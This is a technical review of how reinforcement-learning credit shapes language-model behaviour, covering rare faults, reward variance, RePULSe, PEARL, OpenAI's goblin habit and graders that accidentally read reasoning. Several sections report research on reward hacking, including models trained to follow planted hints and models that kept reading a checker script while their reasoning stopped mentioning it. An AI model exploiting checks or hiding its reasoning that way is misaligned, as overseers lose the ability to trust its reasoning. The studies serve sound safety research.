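A penalty acts directly only on responses that the policy writes during training. If the policy gives the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower in one answer out of a thousand, most batches contain no such answer, so training on them can change its probability only indirectly. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025), training may make a response that was not sampled less likely by making other responses more likely, or a penalty on similar text may generalise to it.

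Even when the fault appears in the samples, the policy may learn nothing. If all eight answers in a group give the wrong year, they score the same, so every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

### The chance of a contrast

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt, and only the fault affects the score. The probability that a group of G responses contains both faulty and faultless ones is

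1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| How often the fault appears | Groups of 8 with a contrast | Groups of 64 with a contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

If each response has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a particular fault, the policy would have to generate 693 responses to have an even chance of producing that fault at least once.

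With RLOO, groups whose responses all score alike contribute nothing to the update. The p(1 − p) factor from the previous section already accounts for this, so these groups don't slow learning any further. The average update is the same for every group size, but when p is 0.1 percent and each group has eight responses, it comes from about one group in 125.

Small groups slow GRPO's correction of rare faults. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so when groups are very large, its average push on the log-odds of a rare fault with probability p is about √p, or 0.032 when p is 0.1 percent. In a group of eight, a fault this rare almost never appears twice, and the average push is only √7 × p, or 0.0026. The faster late stages that Rad and colleagues calculated for GRPO therefore need groups large enough to include the fault regularly.

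Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At those rates, all the responses would score alike in 44 percent of groups of eight and 17 percent of groups of 64. The model had solved 11 percent of the problems either never or every time in 64 attempts. If its true success rates on those problems are exactly 0 or 100 percent, no group size would help. In their simulation, the share of groups whose responses all scored alike also rose during training, because the policy came to solve more of the problems on every attempt.

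Models with the same overall fault rate can differ widely in how many of their groups contain both good and faulty responses. If a model responds unsafely 15 percent of the time to every prompt, 73 percent of groups of eight responses contain both safe and unsafe ones. If it instead always responds unsafely to 15 percent of prompts and never to the rest, every group is either all safe or all unsafe.

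Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used GRPO with groups of eight responses to try to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Its share of unsafe responses went from 15.4 to 15.2 percent, well within the margin of error. They suggest this may be because the responses within a group often scored the same, but they didn't measure how often.

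The researchers had also tried to create a contrast between responses by adding an instruction during training to refuse harmful requests, so that more responses would be safe. They removed the instruction for testing. GRPO still stalled, but another method with the same instruction cut unsafe responses to 9.9 percent. This method adds random noise to the model's parameters to make 30 variants, moves the model towards the variants that score better, and pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. A prompt can then be informative if the variants respond differently from one another, even if each variant always responds the same way. But this method used different training prompts and generated 90,000 responses, compared with 19,200 for GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show why it did better.

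Many training systems avoid groups whose responses all score alike. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO replaces them with new samples, GRESO predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts, and RL-ZVP derives credit from how uncertain the policy was at each token. Replacing or skipping these groups avoids updates that would have done nothing, but it also drops the prompts on which the policy always makes the mistake. Credit based on uncertainty can keep the policy changing, but it doesn't show what a better response would have been.

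### When rewards differ only slightly

Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but learning can also stall when they are merely close. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on how large the gradient for a prompt can be:

size of the gradient ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward over all the responses the policy might write, with rewards between −1 and 1. L is the response length, and γ measures how much the model's raw token scores can change when its parameters change. If σ is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is 100 times smaller. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy can be stuck on a prompt where all its likely responses are bad.

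When every likely response scores close to the average, every advantage is close to zero, so the gradient is small. It can shrink faster than the limit requires. In the two-outcome model from the previous section, it is proportional to σ².

The limit also holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't remove the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

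Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5, both small for the time. Three datasets contained many prompts on which rewards were low and barely varied. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the model was supposed to answer questions about a passage but often continued the passage instead, and all such continuations scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 for supervised training on example answers.

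Razin and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the policy had just failed to find good answers among the enormous number of possible texts. They used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was one the model had learned not to give. Reinforcement learning made little progress on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while models given supervised training soon got them right.

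They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which the minimum time reinforcement learning needs is proportional to 1/σ², while the time for supervised training grows at most in proportion to log(1/σ). Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the minimum time for reinforcement learning 100 times longer, but only doubles the upper limit for supervised training.

The usual ways of speeding up reinforcement learning didn't help on NarrativeQA:

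| Training | Average reward on training questions |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Best of three higher learning rates | 0.053 |
| Best of three higher sampling temperatures | 0.077 |
| Best of three bonuses for varied output | 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges the updates for every prompt, so prompts whose samples all score alike still contribute little to the total update. More random sampling produces more varied text, but almost none of it answers the question. Supervised training raises the probability of a given example answer even if the policy would not have written it. Afterwards, some of the policy's own samples score well, and reinforcement learning can compare them with the ones that score poorly.

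After a short warm-up with 1 percent of the example answers and 40 percent of the usual supervised training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after full supervised training. These experiments didn't use reward models trained on human preferences.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the scores over the initial policy's responses. Training can therefore be very slow even with an accurate reward model, if its scores are close together. The bound applies to both the true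 reward and the reward model's own score.

A policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, if the model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. If the reward model scores one excellent response far above everything else, the policy can improve quickly even when the model ranks almost every pair wrongly.

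To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences. They trained several new reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying how many of the compared responses came from the policy itself. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but narrowed the gaps between scores. The table shows five of the seven rewards they used, on a common scale.

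| Reward used in training | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| New model, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| New model, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| New model, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with narrowed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the narrowed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the new models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training with ArmoRM itself. That lead doesn't last, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may start to fall as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

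After one pass, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for its accuracy on the policy's responses and 0.94 for an average of the two. These figures come from only a few rewards, and one of them was perfectly accurate by design but had little variance, which helps explain the negative correlation. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

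The variance also depends on the policy. Even if a reward model scores the correct year far above the wrong one, the scores hardly vary when the policy almost always writes the wrong one. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another, and in the experiments the best one did differ between policies.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, a 2025 follow-up, adjusts the scores so that they vary more across the initial policy's responses, then uses the adjusted scores in GRPO. The adjustment cannot separate responses to which the reward model gives the same score, and it can magnify noise, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can.

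### Searching for a fault that has become rare

Successful training makes a fault rare, and then the policy seldom writes an example to penalise. RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in October 2025, trains a second language model to find such examples. This sampler learns to write responses that score badly but that the policy might still produce. Its target is a distribution proportional to

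π(y | x) exp(−κ r(x, y))

where π is the policy, r is the reward and κ sets how strongly low scores count. Suppose the policy produces a fault in 0.1 percent of responses, and the fault scores seven points below an ordinary response. With κ = 1, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 1,100, so the fault makes up 52 percent of the target distribution.

Each training step then works as follows:

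1. The policy writes responses, and RLOO updates it in the usual way.
2. The sampler writes its own responses. Software weights them to correct for the difference between the sampler and its target.
3. A second update, with weight α, lowers the policy's probability of the weighted responses.
4. The sampler trains as well, because its target moves as the policy changes.

In the two-outcome model, the second update lowers the fault's log-odds by α times the difference between the fault's share of the target and its share of the policy's responses. With α = 0.1, the decrease in this example is 0.052, compared with 0.007 from the ordinary policy gradient. The gap between the two is largest while the sampler can still find the fault easily, and it shrinks if the fault becomes much rarer, because the fault's share of the target also falls.

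Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a toy problem. DistilGPT2, a small language model, had to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. With only two tokens, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward.

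They then used two more realistic settings, with 20,000 prompts that included ordinary requests and attempts to provoke bad answers. A 135-million-parameter SmolLM model wrote up to 20 tokens in one setting, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 100 in the other. An output counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a low threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the average result and the frequency of bad outputs in the Llama setting, and in the SmolLM setting when bad outputs were already rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with specially optimised prompts, though that test covered only ten.

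Sampling from two models takes roughly twice the compute, so Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, and RePULSe made only half as many updates to the policy. Halving the updates was tolerable because the policies were close to convergence, and more ordinary training would have improved them little. They had chosen a strong KL penalty partly so that the policies would get that close with limited compute. With a weaker penalty, RePULSe could beat ordinary training with the same number of passes through the data, but did much worse than ordinary training with twice as many.

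The approach may also be harder to use on stronger models, because the sampler has little to learn from if a model produces very few bad outputs to begin with. The sampler also has to keep finding new kinds of bad output as the policy changes, and these experiments were too small to show whether it can do that in a large model.

### Starting from partly bad responses

When a fault appears in nearly every response, there are few good responses to compare the faulty ones with. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this by training Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on difficult multiple-choice questions. The models learned to follow a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given a particular answer. The hint always pointed to a wrong option.

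He and colleagues then tried to remove the fault with 1,000 other questions containing hints. GRPO sampled four responses to each question, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one. They measured the exploit rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but answered with the planted answer when they added one. All figures are percentages.

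| Training | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate | Qwen3-4B, accuracy without hints | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8 | 53.8 | 26.1 | 57.5 |
| Model with the fault | 71.9 | 46.8 | 70.3 | 45.5 |
| Supervised training | 3.9 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 57.2 |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 25.1 | 6.6 | 56.1 |
| Supervised warm-up, then GRPO | 1.3 | 40.8 | 7.2 | 56.0 |
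| PEARL | 1.6 | 49.7 | 2.0 | 58.7 |

GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of contrast, because a brief supervised warm-up that gave the policy some normal answers brought the exploit rate down to 1.3 percent. But a lack of contrast would leave the model unchanged, so it doesn't explain why accuracy without hints fell by more than 20 points. The reward for other wrong answers may have contributed. They received −0.2, which was more than the planted answer received, so training reinforced them when a group had no correct answer.

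Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), starts some of the policy's responses partway through a bad one:

1. Before training, the faulty model writes 50 responses to each prompt, and a judge keeps those that show the fault.
2. During training, the policy responds to the prompt alone and also continues two beginnings of these bad responses, each cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens.
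3. The policy writes several continuations from each starting point. The algorithm scores them and compares only those with the same starting point.
4. The update changes the probabilities of the continuations and gives no credit to the supplied beginning.

When the policy continues from a partly bad beginning, some continuations may recover while others complete the mistake, so their scores differ. These beginnings remain useful after the fault becomes rare because they put the policy back in situations it no longer reaches on its own. In the hint task, they probably also helped by supplying good reasoning. The responses used to train the fault into the policy were mostly sound reasoning with a remark about the hint inserted, so a beginning could contain enough sound reasoning to make the correct answer more likely.

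PEARL left out wrong answers other than the planted one instead of scoring them −0.2, and it sampled up to three times as many responses as GRPO. These differences may explain part of its lead on Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-20B a broader fault by training it on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of ordinary open-ended questions. No particular cue triggered these answers, so the researchers used 500 general safety prompts with example answers. Supervised training on these examples reduced the rate to 3.8 percent.

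Here the warm-up made the results worse. GRPO left 0.25 percent of answers harmful without it and 3.15 percent with it, while PEARL left 0.13 percent without it and 1.02 percent with it. With the fault in about 30 percent of answers, even small groups would often include answers both with and without it. The warm-up may have made harmful answers so rare that GRPO had few left to penalise.

### Whether the fault comes back

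A model can stop showing a fault and still relearn it easily. He et al. tested this on GPT-OSS-20B by retraining the corrected models, either on examples like those that created the fault or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table gives the percentage of faulty answers. In the rows on harmful answers, GRPO and PEARL followed a supervised warm-up.

| Fault and later training | Supervised | GRPO | PEARL |
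|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, no further training | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Hints, after 500 examples of the fault | 7.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Hints, after 2,000 examples of the fault | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| Hints, after unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Harmful answers, no further training | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmful answers, after 18,000 insecure-code examples | 14.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

PEARL's correction lasted longest in every row, and the difference was greatest for the broad fault. The unrelated reasoning examples hardly affected that fault under any method.

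Extra sampling explains only part of PEARL's lead. In a separate test without the warm-up, after 18,000 insecure-code examples, 3.2 percent of GRPO's answers were harmful with eight responses per prompt and 1.5 percent with 24. PEARL's rate, also with 24, was 0.12 percent. The bad beginnings were not enough by themselves either. When He and colleagues used them in supervised training, with a correction and a good answer appended, GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 8.4 percent and rose to 35.4 percent after 2,000 examples of the fault. The policy seems to benefit from producing its own recoveries and having them compared with its own failures.

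Supervised training did better in one case. On Qwen3-4B, its correction of the hint-following fault held up about as well as PEARL's after 500 examples of the fault, and better after 2,000. He et al. think this is because the supervised examples addressed the fault directly, by pairing the same kinds of hints with sound reasoning and correct answers.

These faults came from deliberate training on known data. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to provoke or recognise. PEARL also covers only the bad responses that its faulty model generates.

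### What developers need to know beforehand

The remedies require different amounts of knowledge about the fault:

| Remedy | Most useful when | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | the fault or its alternative is uncommon but still appears | a score that separates them |
| Reward model with wider gaps | both versions appear but score alike | samples from the current policy and reliable judgements of them |
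| Safety instruction during training | good responses are too rare | a description of the desired behaviour |
| Supervised warm-up | good responses are too rare | example answers |
| RePULSe | the fault is too rare | prompts that can lead to it and a reward model that scores it low |
| PEARL | the fault is common, or may return later | prompts that provoke it, a model that shows it and a judge that recognises it |

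RePULSe requires the least specific knowledge of the fault. Developers don't have to describe it or collect examples, but the reward model must give low scores to responses that contain it. If a false claim gets the highest score, nothing directs the sampler towards it. PEARL requires a fault that someone has already found, so it suits a developer who has received a complaint and can reproduce the problem.

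Example answers are useful even without a judge that can detect the fault, because supervised training teaches the model to copy them directly. They work best when developers know what triggers the fault and can show the right response to it, as in the hint experiment. Occasionally they work without that knowledge. After GRPO, the Qwen3-4B model had an exploit rate of 74.8 percent, which fell to 5.2 percent after training on the 6,000 reasoning examples, none of which He and colleagues had chosen to address hints. Developers can't rely on this, because the same examples made the corrected GPT-OSS-20B models follow hints more often.

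## Credit that reaches behaviour nobody meant to train

Rewards and penalties also change behaviour that developers never meant to score. Training can reinforce text just because it tends to accompany high scores, as with the small model that learned to follow users' suggestions. Because the model uses the same parameters across contexts, the habit can then spread to contexts where no reward encouraged it.

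### Right answers and longer reasoning

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found both effects in one experiment. Qwen3 models have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes long reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block, so the model starts on its answer immediately. The researchers used GRPO to train models of three sizes on maths problems, only in non-thinking mode and with a reward based only on the final answer.

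The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17 to 43 percent on 90 AIME problems. Its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and expressions of second thoughts, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Both changes made it more like the original model in thinking mode.

A slight association between correctness and thinking-mode text helps explain why the reward had this effect. Zhu and colleagues sampled responses from the original model and used its own probabilities to measure how closely each one resembled thinking-mode text. Among responses to the same question, correct ones ranked only 3 percentile points higher on average than wrong ones, but one gradient step computed from these responses moved the model's internal activity towards thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages among responses to the same question, the activity moved slightly away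 from thinking mode, so the effect depended on which responses got the credit.

The longer reasoning came largely from the other mode, through the parameters that the two modes share. Zhu and colleagues took a small part of the trained model's internal activity that separates the two modes and reset it to the original model's values while the trained model wrote its answers. Accuracy fell from 41.1 to 24.4 percent. The original model's accuracy was 18.9 percent, so the reset removed 75 percent of the improvement. Resetting an equally large part, chosen for its high variance without regard to the modes, removed 22 percent. When they tripled the size of the training update, about half the responses contained the marker that ends a reasoning block, even though the prompt had already closed the block. The original model had not written the marker once in 1,260 responses.

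### The goblins in ChatGPT

The unintended change in that experiment raised accuracy, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one that had no such benefit. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

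The creatures appeared especially often in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with it as without it. Part of this gap comes from the instruction itself, since a model told to use language playfully will produce more odd metaphors even without special training.

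OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this reward was higher for the responses with creature words. If the words had been unrelated to the reward, the figure should have been around 50 percent.

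The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of "goblin" rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. Shared parameters would produce this pattern if training raised the word's raw score by the same amount in every context. The softmax formula would then multiply the word's odds by the same factor, whether they started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise is good evidence for this, though a second training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested it more directly.

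Supervised training can spread a habit further. Developers often use a model's responses as examples for later training. If those responses mention goblins, a model trained on them learns to mention goblins without being rewarded for it. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, and its investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

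### Whether the reward or the credit was wrong

OpenAI gives two explanations for the original rise. One is that it unknowingly gave especially high rewards for creature metaphors, which would be a reward error. The other is that training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happened to contain creatures. That would be a credit error, because the scores for playfulness could all be right.

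Comparing scores with and without the word can't separate these explanations. Suppose a reward model scores only playfulness and ignores goblins:

| Response | Share of responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a goblin | 20% | 8 |
| Playful, without a goblin | 30% | 8 |
| Plain | 50% | 6 |

Responses with a goblin score 8 on average and the others 6.75, so a goblin appears to add 1.25 points, but adding or deleting one would not change any score. Training would still make goblins more common through trait hitchhiking, which the Price equation describes. The covariance between goblins and reward is 0.2, so a small exponentiated update with step size η raises the share of responses with a goblin by 0.2η.

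The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the reward model gives higher scores for the word itself, developers can retrain the reward model or subtract the bonus. If goblins only accompany good playful writing, developers have to break the association, for instance by crediting only the text that makes a response playful instead of every token. Even that might not be enough, because a goblin metaphor can be what makes a response playful. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was the repetition across millions of responses, and scoring each response separately can't detect that.

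The spread to other prompts was a credit error under either explanation, because the Nerdy reward never applied there.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. The filtering was necessary because removing a reward stops further reinforcement but leaves the habit in examples the model has already written. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Such an instruction changes the model's output probabilities only for prompts that include it.

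Correcting one rewarded habit can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. They repeated each setting four times. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. In their explanation, features such as length and confidence are correlated with one another and with quality, so when one no longer raises the reward, training increases the others instead.

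### From the answer back to the reasoning

Credit can also spread within a single response. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of unwanted behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI showed that penalising these signs can remove them from the reasoning while the behaviour continues, and proposed penalising only final answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising only the answer can still change the reasoning before it.

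The policy gradient shows how. Let z be the reasoning and y the answer. The reward is T + P, where T is the reward for completing the task and P is a penalty (zero or negative) that depends only on the text of the answer. Leaving out the baseline, the gradient has one term for the reasoning and one for the answer:

∇J = E[(T + P) ∇ log π(z | x)] + E[(T + P) ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

The product P ∇ log π(z | x) assigns the reasoning credit for a penalty on the answer. This matters because the policy conditions the answer on the reasoning, so whatever the reasoning mentions is more likely to appear in the answer. Suppose half the responses mention a hint in their reasoning, and the answer mentions it in 80 percent of those responses and 20 percent of the others. A penalty on mentions in the answer then has a contingency of 0.6 for mentions in the reasoning. In the two-outcome model, the log-odds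 of mentioning the hint in the reasoning fall by 0.15ηc per update, even though the penalty depends only on the answer. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover.

The product P ∇ log π(y | x, z) is meant to change only the answer, but the same parameters also produce the reasoning. A model that learns not to mention hints in its answers may therefore stop mentioning them in its reasoning too. Drori and colleagues call this parametric feedback spillover.

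Each mechanism has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the penalty P from the part of the gradient that concerns the reasoning, so the reasoning gets credit only for T while the answer still gets T + P. This blocks the first mechanism, but the reasoning and the answer still share parameters. The other remedy uses separate models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the answer, so learning to phrase answers differently doesn't alter the parameters behind the reasoning. With separate models alone, the mind's reasoning still receives credit for the penalty, so both remedies are needed to block both mechanisms.

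Drori and colleagues tested them in three environments:

- **Terminal.** Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking script. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the only reliable way to get it was to read it from the script. The penalty applied if the model's output contained the word "verifier" or, in another version, if a language model judged that the output mentioned reading the script's code.
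- **Polynomials.** A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied if the answer contained the derivative in fully expanded form.
- **Hints.** Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had randomised, with a hint that gave the answer. The penalty applied if the model's answer mentioned the hint.

The table shows the training reward, T + P, and how often the reasoning contained the text or topic that the penalty targeted in the answer. The figures are approximate averages over ten runs.

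| Environment | In reasoning, penalty only | In reasoning, both remedies | Reward, penalty only | Reward, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word match | 0% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal, judge | 6% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Polynomials | near 0% | 26% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hints | low | high | high | near 0 |

The penalty on answers changed the reasoning every time. In the terminal and hint environments, the models kept getting the answer from the script or the hint, but their reasoning mentioned it less. In the terminal environment, the two remedies together prevented this drop in mentions without lowering reward. With the judge, the reasoning had mentioned reading the code only 17 percent of the time even without a penalty, so there were fewer mentions to preserve.

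In the polynomial result, if the expanded derivative is missing from the reasoning, the model may have used another method, such as the product rule. The penalty changed how the model worked, but the model didn't conceal anything in its reasoning. This is still a clear case of misplaced credit, because the penalty applied only to the answer.

In the hint environment, the remedies together kept the reasoning mentioning the hint about as often as it did without a penalty, but the training reward dropped almost to zero. Each remedy alone preserved mentions to some extent and also lowered the reward. One possible reason is that it is hard to write an answer that doesn't mention the hint after reasoning that openly discusses it, and spillover had been removing that difficulty.

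These were small models in artificial tasks that didn't require the text that disappeared. The results don't contradict earlier work, which found that reasoning stays informative when a model has to write it out to solve the problem.

### Rewards that read the reasoning by accident

Reasoning has also received credit directly, by mistake. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, the language models that score responses during reinforcement learning, had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. This went against the company's own policy. The Mexican news site SDP Noticias lists three errors:

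| Purpose of the reward | Models affected | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward useful work | GPT-5.4 Thinking | under 0.6% |
| Reward useful work | GPT-5.4 mini | under 1.5% |
| Penalise needless confirmation questions | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | not given |
| Penalise successful prompt injections (instructions planted in text the model reads) | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | under 0.3% |

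GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI corrected the rewards and expanded an automatic system that searches the inputs to its rewards for reasoning text.

None of these rewards targeted the reasoning. But a grader that sees the reasoning may score the same answer lower because of a remark in that reasoning, and training then makes the remark less likely.

OpenAI concluded that the errors had little or no effect on how much the models' reasoning reveals about their behaviour, and it shared an early draft of its findings with outside researchers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees and describes the evidence. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't read it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. A measure of how well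 the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same result on this measure, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately scored the reasoning, nearly always on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

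According to the review, this evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these measurements to detect. If two graders with different instructions disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, comparing them can't reveal a 1 percent effect of seeing the reasoning. A small effect can still add up in a long training run. Redwood Research estimates that if the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's overall variation, a million training samples change the reasoning about as much as 100 samples in which the reasoning determines the whole reward.

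An average can also hide a strong effect on one rare behaviour. In the review's example, a model mentions a goal its developers wouldn't want in 0.1 percent of the affected samples, and the grader marks it down every time. The penalty then has a high contingency for that remark, and training could remove it while every average stays the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind at about 3 percent. It gives 1.5 percent as the affected share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figure that SDP Noticias reports for GPT-5.4 mini. On that basis, the remark would appear in about 15 of every million samples. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

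Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered office work, the use of graphical computer interfaces, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily use it, but in some cases the code included preference models, which score the text they receive. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons.

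Redwood Research thinks other sources of credit may matter more than these accidents. Penalties on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, and a model that learns from an earlier model's outputs can inherit its habits, as GPT-5.5 apparently inherited the habit of mentioning goblins.

### What an audit can find

To check whether training favours a feature, an auditor can compare the scores of responses to the same prompt:

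uplift = average score with the feature − average score without it

Using the same prompt keeps differences between prompts out of the result. If creature words are more common in answers to easy questions, for example, they don't get credit for the questions being easy. The sign of the uplift shows whether the reward pushes the feature up or down, even if the reward model is responding to something else that tends to appear with it. The size of the uplift matters too, but the 76.2 percent in OpenAI's audit is the share of datasets with a positive uplift, so it shows that the preference was widespread but not how strong it was.

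To find out whether the reward model responds to the feature itself, an auditor has to change that feature and nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each response with the feature changed. Rewriting tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos, so *RATE* has the model rewrite the text again to restore the feature, and compares the two rewrites.

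Suppose a response with a goblin and several typos scores 7.0. A rewrite without the goblin scores 7.4 because it also corrects the typos, so the goblin appears to have lowered the score by 0.4. A second rewrite puts the goblin back and scores 7.5. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference of 0.1 is the effect of the goblin. The method works if the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's own. In the earlier example of a reward model that scores only playfulness, this test would give 0 and the uplift would be 1.25. An auditor who measured both would know that goblins were going to spread and that retraining the reward model to ignore them wouldn't help.

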